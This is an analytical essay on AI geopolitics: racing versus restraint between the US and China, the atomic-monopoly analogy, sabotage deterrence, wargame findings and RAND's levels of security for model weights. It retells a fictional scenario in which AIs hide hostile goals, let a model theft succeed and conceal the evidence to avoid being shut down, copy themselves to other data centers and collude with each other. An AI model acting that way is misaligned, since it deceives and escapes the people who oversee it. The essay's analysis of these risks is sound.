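People could also lose control in a balanced world without war or rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, companies and governments need people less. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that lets a faster and cheaper AI decide, and an army that waits for a human officer may lose to one that doesn't. Each step looks sensible to whoever takes it, but after enough steps people may be unable to take the decisions back, because the economy and the state no longer depend on people.

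Rivalry between states would keep this pressure up as long as the balance lasted. A single dominant state could slow the handover without fearing that another country would overtake it.

Even without foreign rivals, however, companies inside the dominant state would still compete for customers, and politicians would still compete for power. Its government could collect taxes from automated companies and keep order with robots, so it might need its own citizens less than any government before it. In a balanced world, people who lost their influence in one country might keep it in another. This is an advantage of balance, but balanced states would still need an agreement to slow down together, which a single power could do without.

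### More chances for a fatal mistake

Having more AGI projects also raises the risk that one of them builds an AGI that nobody can stop. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly 10 percent with two projects and about 23 percent with five.

This seems to contradict the argument that a hundred AGIs are safer than one, but the two calculations make different assumptions about what happens when good and bad AIs coexist. Each additional project makes the world more dangerous if a single hostile AGI can kill everyone whatever the friendly ones do, but can make it safer if friendly AGIs can protect people from hostile ones. Which is true depends on whether attack is easier than defense, which may vary by field. A state can repair its software before an attack, but protecting a whole population from a new virus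 is much harder.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that more projects may not make people safer on balance. They note that more projects would make it harder for humanity to decide never to build power-seeking AGI, and harder to find and disable a dangerous one. They are more confident about measures that would help defenders, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically, and about making failed attacks worse for the attacker.

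Someone can consistently support a balance among two or three states with AGI and want to keep it from everyone else. Fearon thinks the main threat from AGI is small groups using it to make biological or chemical weapons, rather than a great-power war. Theft makes it difficult to keep AGI from such groups, because the thief may guard its copy no better than the owner did.

### A story about three AIs

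The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario set in 2027. Three American companies are within a month of each other, and a Chinese company that was six months behind has caught up by stealing a model. The most advanced American model, Agent-4, has secretly developed goals that conflict with those of its developers. Agent-4 helps run its company's security, and it lets the next Chinese theft succeed and hides the evidence because it expects the company to shut it down.

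The Chinese company gives the stolen weights to its own leading model, Deep-1, to study. Deep-1 is also hostile to its owners, and the two AIs agree to work together. So the theft gives China a better model, but it also brings together two AIs that neither government controls.

Meanwhile, the rival American company Elaris has built Elara-3, an AI that really is friendly. The US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other, then orders Agent-4 shut down and moves most of the computing power of Agent-4's owner to Elaris. By then Agent-4 has copied itself to other data centers. It publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept, including Russia, India and Brazil. In December, Iranian drones strike an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify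 a nuclear response.

The two hostile AIs think they have about a 10 percent chance of taking over the world, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts, and the White House agrees. The AIs then design another AI, Consensus-1, which will run on most of the world's AI chips and enforce the deal. Most governments believe they are signing an arms control treaty and know nothing about the division of space. They have to shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power until the special chips for Consensus-1 are ready.

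The outcome depends on American computing power, a friendly Elara-3, and a way to enforce promises. The United States has enough chips to overtake the hostile AIs within months, so those AIs prefer a deal to waiting. Without a friendly AI, nobody would be strong enough to bargain for humanity. Each side would break the deal if it later became strong enough, so they need an enforcer that neither can overpower.

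The AI Futures Project partly agrees with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein that having more companies raises the chance that one builds a friendly AI, though the scenario's main writer says he is more optimistic about this than the rest of the team. He also expects close competition to make every company spend less on safety, and is unsure whether friendly AIs would usually beat hostile ones. Friendly AIs benefit from human support and don't have to keep up a false story, but hostile ones can break laws, act without permission and attack wherever defense is hardest.

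The story's writer thinks the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and says he chose the peaceful ending largely because it was easier to work out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the story "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", though he takes it seriously because war games run by the project often go this way. The balance in the story also lasts only a few months. Several powers survive long enough to bargain, but they agree on a single enforcer, Consensus-1, and everyone submits to it. The United States later leads a world government.

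### The atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs, and spies helped to end that monopoly.

The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team in 1944. He explained implosion, in which ordinary explosives compress nuclear material until it detonates, and supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its components and important dimensions, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's account of the historian David Holloway's research (1995). Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently gave the Soviet Union details of the same type of bomb and of several ways to purify plutonium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Theodore Hall*. Oscar Seborer, an engineer, also passed on information about the bomb's design, and his role stayed hidden for 70 years, according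 to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

Holloway believes that espionage saved the Soviet Union months or even years of work on the atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, while American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date. If two years is right, the American monopoly would have lasted about six years without the espionage, instead of four. What the spies stole was closer to algorithmic secrets than to model weights, because the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium, which took most of the time.

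Hall's reasons were close to Waltz's. He had joined a project meant to beat Germany to the bomb. By the summer of 1944 the German army was retreating, and he began to worry that the real target would be the Soviet Union, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*. That year, aged 19, he contacted a Soviet agent. More than 50 years later, in two written statements reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944*, he didn't admit to any specific act of espionage but made it clear that he had thought the world would be safer if Moscow had the bomb. Other spies also hoped to prevent nuclear war by making sure that no country had a monopoly, while some were committed communists, the espionage historian John Earl Haynes says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

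The Nuclear Museum notes that the FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but prosecutors never charged him. Hall was 19 when he decided on his own to help change the balance of power, and an AI company employee with access to the weights could do the same.

### What the United States did with its monopoly

After bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States used its nuclear monopoly rather cautiously. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but he supplied the city by air instead of attacking. Meanwhile, the American monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of most of eastern Europe.

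Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to secure peace. Truman's government disowned the speech. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the West was not inclined to exploit its advantage through risky expansion, much less preventive war.

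Hall's fear did not come true during the four years of the monopoly, which is some evidence that a democracy can hold a dangerous lead without abusing it. But the United States was not strong enough to win easily. It had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and an attack might have led the Soviet army to overrun western Europe. Monteiro doesn't count the United States of 1945 to 1949 as a sole great power, because Soviet ground forces balanced its bombs. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would not face that deterrent, so American restraint in the 1940s is weak evidence of what such a state would do.

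The theft did not make the United States accept parity. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and four days later Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open how much the confession affected that order but says the case definitely influenced a second one. According to an opinion article from the Hoover Institution, Fuchs's disclosures sped up all American work on nuclear weapons and so kept the United States ahead. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955. A government that discovered the theft of its AGI might also speed up, when it had hoped to use its lead for safety work.

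The period after the monopoly ended was dangerous too. The Korean War began ten months after the Soviet test, and some historians think having the bomb made Stalin more willing to approve the North Korean invasion. Crises over Berlin and Cuba followed. During the 1962 Cuban crisis, a Soviet submarine might have fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships if one officer, Vasily Arkhipov, had not objected.

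The Cuban missile crisis, the worst of the Cold War, came while the United States was far ahead and the Soviet Union was trying to catch up, so parity does not explain all of the Cold War's dangers. In 1962 the United States had seven or eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and one of Khrushchev's reasons for putting missiles in Cuba was to narrow the gap. The numbers became roughly equal only in the 1970s. The present situation in AI is more like that of 1962 than like either a monopoly or a stable balance.

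Supporters of a balance can fairly cite the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other in an open war. Deterrence may be part of the reason, and so may the restraint of individuals like Arkhipov, but we can't tell from one Cold War how much was luck.

### Bombs don't copy themselves

A state that stole the design of the atomic bomb still had to make every bomb from scarce material. By 1964, 15 years after the first Soviet test, only five countries had tested one. Stolen weights are a finished product. If the file leaked further, five countries could have it within a week, so a theft meant to create two equal powers could easily create more.

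The four-year American lead in atomic bombs did not grow by itself, as a lead in AGI might, because bombs can't design better bombs. If one state stole another's model, the two might be level for a few weeks, until the one with more chips pulled ahead again. The nuclear balance could survive unequal numbers of warheads because a few hundred that survive an attack are enough to deter almost anyone. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point, beyond which being behind no longer matters. If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons may continue to provide one.

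Unlike a bomb, an AGI could have goals of its own. Theodore Hall, who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, could reasonably expect Soviet leaders to control how a Soviet bomb was used. A stolen AGI might not obey the thief any better than it obeyed its owner. If the two copies shared a hostile goal and found a way to communicate, they might cooperate against both governments.

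## The case for mutual restraint

Supporters of a long lead and supporters of a balance disagree about how many states should have advanced AI, but most of them expect states to keep building it. Supporters of restraint want rival states to hold back together. They argue that racing, whether to lead or to stay level, is worse than not racing, even for the state that would come first. Each state could keep the AI systems it has and stay out of a race to build superintelligence as long as its rivals did the same, so there would be no superintelligent model to steal.

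### Two beliefs behind a race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for restraint from premises that supporters of a race accept. They say that anyone who thinks the United States must race has to hold two beliefs. One is that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, since coming second would otherwise be tolerable. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to ensure their own survival. If they didn't, the United States would have no reason to think that China was racing.

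The first belief is true only if military power grows in a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual growth or interfere long before the leader became unbeatable. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, which Aschenbrenner expects and Fearon doubts. Katzke and Futerman take no side on whether the belief is true, but they point out that if it is, and China's leaders know it, China has a very strong reason to stop the American project.

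### Espionage or attack

Suppose the United States starts a crash program to build superintelligence. If Chinese spies can copy the results, China keeps pace at a fraction of the cost, and the United States has taken the risks of a race without getting the lead. If the spies fail, China can expect that it will soon be unable to defend itself against the United States, and it may attack while it still can.

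A preventive attack of this kind could be non-nuclear. Katzke and Futerman mention cyberattacks and conventional weapons, as well as small nuclear weapons, aimed at data centers and chip factories. A government that believed a limited strike could remove the American lead might prefer the risk of striking to permanent insecurity. It would have to strike before the superintelligence was finished, because the argument assumes that nothing could deter the United States afterwards. Chinese strategists value mutual vulnerability between nuclear powers, and a successful American project would end it.

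Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that, even before anyone has superintelligence, fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could lead a state to keep its missiles ready to launch at the first ambiguous warning.

Strong security could make an attack more likely. To stop a determined state from stealing the weights, a government would probably have to concentrate the project in a few guarded places, which a rival could more easily destroy in a single strike. Strong security would also block espionage, which gives the rival a less violent way to keep up.

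Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which a state could race without much risk of war:

- **The rival doesn't know what is at stake.** But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- **The leader hides its progress.** They think this is unlikely, because a rival can monitor the project's electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers.
- **The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning.** In that case it may hold off, but only in a very close race where both sides put almost everything into speed. The leader would have no months to spare for safety.

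Theft could bring about the last of these conditions. A government that can copy the leader's models has less need to bomb the leader's data centers, so poor security might help keep the peace. The leader would lose its time for safety work, but supporters of a balance might accept that loss.

The threat of attack is harder to judge. Striking American data centers would risk nuclear war to prevent a danger that might never arrive, and a government whose spies had partly succeeded might prefer to wait. Katzke and Futerman argue that an attack could be rational but don't estimate how likely one is.

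Avoiding war would not be enough, they add. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's if the owner lost control of it. An AI that far ahead of all others would probably have improved very quickly, leaving little time to adapt the methods for controlling it. If the owner kept control, the company, official or agency in charge would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. That would make a coup much easier, so the United States could lose the democracy it had raced to protect even if it won the race.

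### Two kinds of dilemma

A supporter of racing can accept all this and still say that a race is unavoidable. The usual argument is that the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced.

Katzke and Futerman think a trust dilemma describes the situation better. In a trust dilemma, racing is the best response to a rival that races, but holding back is the best response to a rival that holds back. They illustrate it with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

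| What the states do | Payoff to state A | Payoff to state B |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 2 |
| A races, B holds back | 2 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

Their original table matches their explanation only if the second number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row, so the payoffs above use that reading. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither state gains by changing course alone.

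Whether A should hold back depends on how much it trusts B to do the same. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better for A if *p* is more than one ninth, or about 11 percent. These payoffs are invented, so the 11 percent threshold is not an estimate of how much trust the United States and China need. The example illustrates Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect verification can suffice if a race is bad enough for both states.

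### One number at a time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and change one payoff at a time. The numbers are the same for both states and are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Outcome for a state | Racing view | After counting the risks | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | **5** |
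| It races alone | 4 | 4 | **3** | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first change lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also undermines the safety research meant to prevent one. Much of that research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities and goals, and a worrying result is of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. But the situation is still a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3.

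Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. Very advanced AI might dominate a rival that was 15 steps behind but not one that was a single step behind. They think getting far ahead is difficult when the rival can steal the weights, sabotage the project or bomb it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy at this point. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint both have a payoff of 3, but if the rival races, racing has a payoff of 1 and restraint has a payoff of 0. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race.

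The last change raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5. States that cooperate could share safety research, agree on rules for testing and lower the risk of war. This finally produces a trust dilemma, in which a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on cooperation being possible and very valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to cooperation during the Cold War, but they don't estimate how likely today's rivals are to cooperate enough.

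Katzke and Futerman also leave open what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. Human extinction might be much worse than foreign domination, in which case holding back would be better even against a racing rival if a mutual race made extinction likely enough. When scientists wondered whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Few governments are likely to agree, but Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't depend on this view.

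No rival is certain to race, and a state can influence what its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no real race to AGI yet, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers moved between countries, and many developers published their weights. If the United States started racing out of fear of China, it might cause China to race too. Trump's refusal to slow down suggests that this argument has had little effect on him.

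### Deterrence by sabotage

If neither side trusts the other to hold back, each could threaten to wreck the other's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that raced to build superintelligence could expect its rivals to respond with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. If every state expected this, none would try. In terms of the payoffs above, the threat makes racing alone less attractive.

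But a saboteur has to know what to attack and when, and an AI project's progress is hard to see from outside because it consists mostly of research and software. A state that overestimates a rival's progress may start a needless war, while one that underestimates it may let the rival finish first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced AI in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival has begun to hide its work. The government considers firing missiles at the data center to keep its threat credible.

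One reply is that large projects are hard to hide, for the reasons Katzke and Futerman give. Spies can also find out what satellites can't see. If they copy a model's weights, their government can test the model and learn how capable it was on the day of the theft. A threat can deter a rival even if the state making it doesn't detect everything, because the rival can't be sure of going unnoticed.

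These replies work better for huge training runs than for new methods, which a small team can develop anywhere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that better methods and chips will eventually let developers go beyond today's frontier without large data centers. Sabotage could therefore delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it for good.

They also worry that AI projects may get good enough at finding and fixing their own weaknesses to resist both spies and hackers, leaving rivals with only missiles to threaten them with. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar dilemma, in which a state that makes its weights very hard to steal also makes its project hard to sabotage quietly, and so makes a violent attack more likely.

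Deterrence also fails if one government doesn't know that the others are serious. Rivals might even train their AIs to fight and outmaneuver each other, which could make the AIs more inclined to seek power. But a few years of deterrence could give researchers time to make AI safer and governments time to reach an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether sabotage threats or an open race would be more likely to cause nuclear war, and they leave open whether states should try deterrence.

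### Forty-three games

Nobody has seen states race to superintelligence, but people have simulated it in a role-playing game, Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game held between 2020 and 2024. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. They invest in research, negotiate, spy on each other and sometimes go to war, while facilitators decide what happens, partly by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

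The theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Late in the game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in hacking. The side with better hackers could then copy the other's work, sometimes even when companies and governments had pooled their defenses. A theft in the final turn changed the race immediately, leading sometimes to attacks, sometimes to negotiations, and sometimes to both sides going ahead with their own AI.

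In the last turn, more than one team often reached the most advanced AI. The facilitator then rolled separately for the safety of each team's system, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending. Having several teams level therefore added chances of disaster without adding protection, but this was a result of the game's rules.

In "quite a few games", the side in second place attacked to stop the leader. In a typical example, China and Tencent worked together to halt Alphabet's project by hacking it, or to steal the technology. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games, and military conflict never improved the outcome. The facilitators think the side in second place usually felt justified in attacking because no treaty guaranteed its independence once the leader had won. They came to see such a guarantee as critical, though they don't know what would stop the winner from breaking it.

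The games are less encouraging about restraint. The parties agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator then asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one important party cheated. No team delayed using its most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

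These games are weak evidence about real governments. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were Europeans or Americans, many of whom worked on AI or were training to. They might portray a Chinese leader inaccurately, and they took risks knowing that nobody would die. The games do make it more plausible that people under pressure would think of theft and attacks by a runner-up, but we can't infer from them how often states would do either.

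### Checking that nobody cheats

The players' cheating suggests that an agreement would need good verification. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who explain that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to catch a cheat can also expose a state's military secrets. AI in general is a poor candidate for arms control, because civilians and soldiers use much the same systems and use them everywhere.

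Katzke and Futerman expect the development of superintelligence to be easier to monitor. It would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet. States could keep those data centers separate from the computers that run their military AI, so that inspectors would see fewer secrets. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could reveal some of what satellites and inspectors miss.

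But companies use enormous data centers for ordinary commercial models too, and it may be hard to tell the next commercial model from a step towards superintelligence. Inspectors would probably have to look inside the data centers, where they might learn how to steal the weights. Katzke and Futerman also concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

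Theft also makes inspectors' work harder, because a state that steals a model skips the training run they are looking for. It would still need chips to run and improve the model, so an agreement that tracked chips would be harder to evade than one that looked only for new training runs. A limit that everyone respected would also reduce the damage from theft, because nobody would have built a model above the limit for a thief to steal.

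Researchers disagree about how much enforcement would be needed if inspectors caught a state cheating. Katzke and Futerman think rational states would need little, since fear of the race and of the conflict it would cause might be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say penalties would have to be very strong and might have to follow even small violations. They add that few people have made concrete proposals beyond severe economic sanctions.

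### When one side expects to win

Verification can reassure a state that fears its rival, but it does little to restrain one that wants to win. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, mutual restraint is worth 5. If one state values winning alone at 6, it will race whatever its rival does. The rival expects this and races too, because racing is then worth 1 to it and holding back is worth 0. So an agreement can collapse even if only one government expects a decisive advantage that it can safely use.

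Governments' beliefs about the danger of a race also determine how reliable verification has to be. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one instead, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore goes ahead. It would hold back only if an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10 percent, so it would need to be more than 90 percent sure that China was complying, compared with 11 percent under the payoffs in their other example. Their claim that verification can be far from perfect holds only if governments think a race is very dangerous.

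Katzke and Futerman would answer that a government hoping for a decisive advantage ought to be more afraid of a race, because an AI strong enough to provide that advantage would be unusually hard to control. This is a good argument, but it can restrain only leaders who accept it, and a president who trusts his engineers to control AI might not.

The prospect of theft could persuade a leading state to accept a limit even when arguments for restraint do not, because it has less to gain by racing if it expects spies to copy its model within weeks. But the follower may become less interested in an agreement, because it can keep up cheaply by stealing models as long as the leader keeps building. Before signing, the leader would also want some assurance that the theft would stop, which is hard to verify.

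### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, though not about a limit of this kind. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026 that would meet by November. The name sounds more ambitious than the plan because Trump and his officials use "superintelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains.

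In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI dialogue with China had begun. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and said they were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He also warned against illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

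Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. It is unclear whether the formal session due by November took place.

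These steps could make an accidental war less likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI may leave commanders so little time to decide that a hotline call comes too late, and keeping humans involved in military decisions might slow those decisions down. Exchanging test methods could also help each side judge how dangerous the other's models are. But the announced measures don't limit what either country may build, and they include no inspections. They are much closer to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis than to a treaty limiting missiles.

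Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the affair. The two presidents expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

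## Whether frontier weights can be kept from a determined state

Without an agreed limit on AI, each country has to rely on its own security to keep its models from being stolen. The level of security it needs depends on who wants the models and how badly.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND developed the usual scale for rating the security of model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), after interviewing 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The scale sorts attacks into five classes by the money, skill and time behind them, and defines five matching security levels. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop attacks of that class. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) lists the resources behind each class. It accompanies *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project in which China steals the leading American model.

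| Level | Attacks it should stop | Budget | Duration | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | up to $1,000 | days | not given |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | up to $10,000 | weeks | not given |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | up to $1 million | months | about 10 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | up to $10 million | a year | about 100 |
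| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | up to $1 billion | several years | about 1,000 |

The most capable states can run more than a hundred operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. If China's leaders believed that an American company was about to build AGI, they would almost certainly use one of that handful to try to steal it. A company with an AGI to protect therefore needs SL5. Even SL5 is no guarantee, because RAND defines it as security that could plausibly be claimed to stop *most* top-priority operations, and a state that fails can try again.

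RAND counted 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and many of them have little to do with hacking. A company with excellent software security can still lose its model through one employee, so extra effort in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

### What SL5 would demand

RAND's first two security levels require ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. At the third, SL3, a company assumes that the attacker may already be inside, or may have studied the system longer than the people who built it. It gives fewer people access and protects the weights with two independent layers of defense. SL4 requires four layers, and the company has to build the most critical protections into hardware because it can no longer trust software.

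SL5 requires eight layers of security. The weights stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. Nobody works unsupervised in the room where the weights are kept, and even people allowed in can't take large amounts of data out. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. If a serious fault interrupts the service, engineers may be unable to fix it because they can't connect an outside device to find the cause.

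In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. Companies would need equipment that nobody had developed, such as a secure device that runs a model without exposing its weights, and they would probably need help from national security agencies. But RAND left out measures that would require new research, so the remaining work is mostly engineering, though some of it may take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at a technical standard for SL5 in AI data centers, designed to interfere with work as little as possible.

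The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat. Dean expected frontier models to be about 8 terabytes by the end of 2026. If a company's hardware let only one megabyte per second leave the data center, copying that much data would take about three months. But a company with millions of customers also needs bandwidth to send them answers. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

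The experts disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever much hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's upper levels are a compromise between these views, so a company that met every SL5 requirement still couldn't be sure its weights were safe.

### Two months and one kilobyte

Dean rates the protection of weights and algorithmic secrets separately. For weights, a company reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of withstanding an attacker of the matching class who tries to steal its frontier model in under two months. For secrets, it must have the same chance of losing at most one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes of notes and code from the past month. One kilobyte is a paragraph or two of text.

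Passing the two-month test would not be enough to protect a long lead. Suppose a company passes with exactly a 95 percent chance of stopping each attempt, and the attacker tries again every two months. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.95³, or 86 percent, over six months, 74 percent over a year and 54 percent over two years. So if the United States had the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, and its leading company had SL5, China would have almost an even chance of stealing a frontier model before the lead ran out.

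This calculation is crude. A company that has survived ten attempts may have better security than anyone thought, in which case its chances are better than 95 percent. But attackers learn from failure, and more than one state may be trying.

Research secrets are much harder to protect than weights. Dean says stealing them requires moving about a million times less data, but his own figures, one kilobyte and two terabytes a month, give a ratio of two billion. Weights also stay in data centers, while he estimates that around 1,000 people at a leading American company had broad access to its research ideas and could probably reproduce them from memory.

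Two years after its first report on this problem, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect. For example, the attention mechanism, which today's language models rely on, is simple enough that someone could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. The report's main remedy is to divide research into compartments so that few people know all of it. The researchers think a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 but its ideas only at level 2. Rivals would then have trouble copying its model but could still learn how to build a similar one. Some ideas, though, are worth stealing for only a few weeks before others discover them independently.

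### How well the companies protect their models now

AI companies say little about their security in public, and RAND accepts that they can't responsibly reveal all of it. Dean estimated that at the end of 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL2 for weights, mainly because around 1,000 employees could work with the weights directly. He thought Google might be at SL3. He expected the leading American company to reach SL3 for weights by the end of 2026 but to remain at SL2 for secrets. If he was right, the best-protected American models are still two levels below the security needed to stop a top-priority Chinese operation.

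The companies' recent statements suggest that their security is improving from a weak start. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their training delays to tighten security. Anthropic's 18,000 repairs were a lot of work, but they mean that one of the most safety-minded companies had thousands of unfixed problems in the systems around its models. Outsiders can't determine a company's security level from such statements.

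On April 30, 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The senators asked how the companies guard against Chinese espionage and disloyal employees, whether they can prevent Chinese agents from stealing their models, and whether they would tell the government about a threat (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026).

Five months later, Representative Ro Khanna asked much the same questions. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China. Alper reports in the Reuters story *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on September 30. He requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights, and a description of their defenses.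 He warned that a theft by China could instantly wipe out the American lead. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

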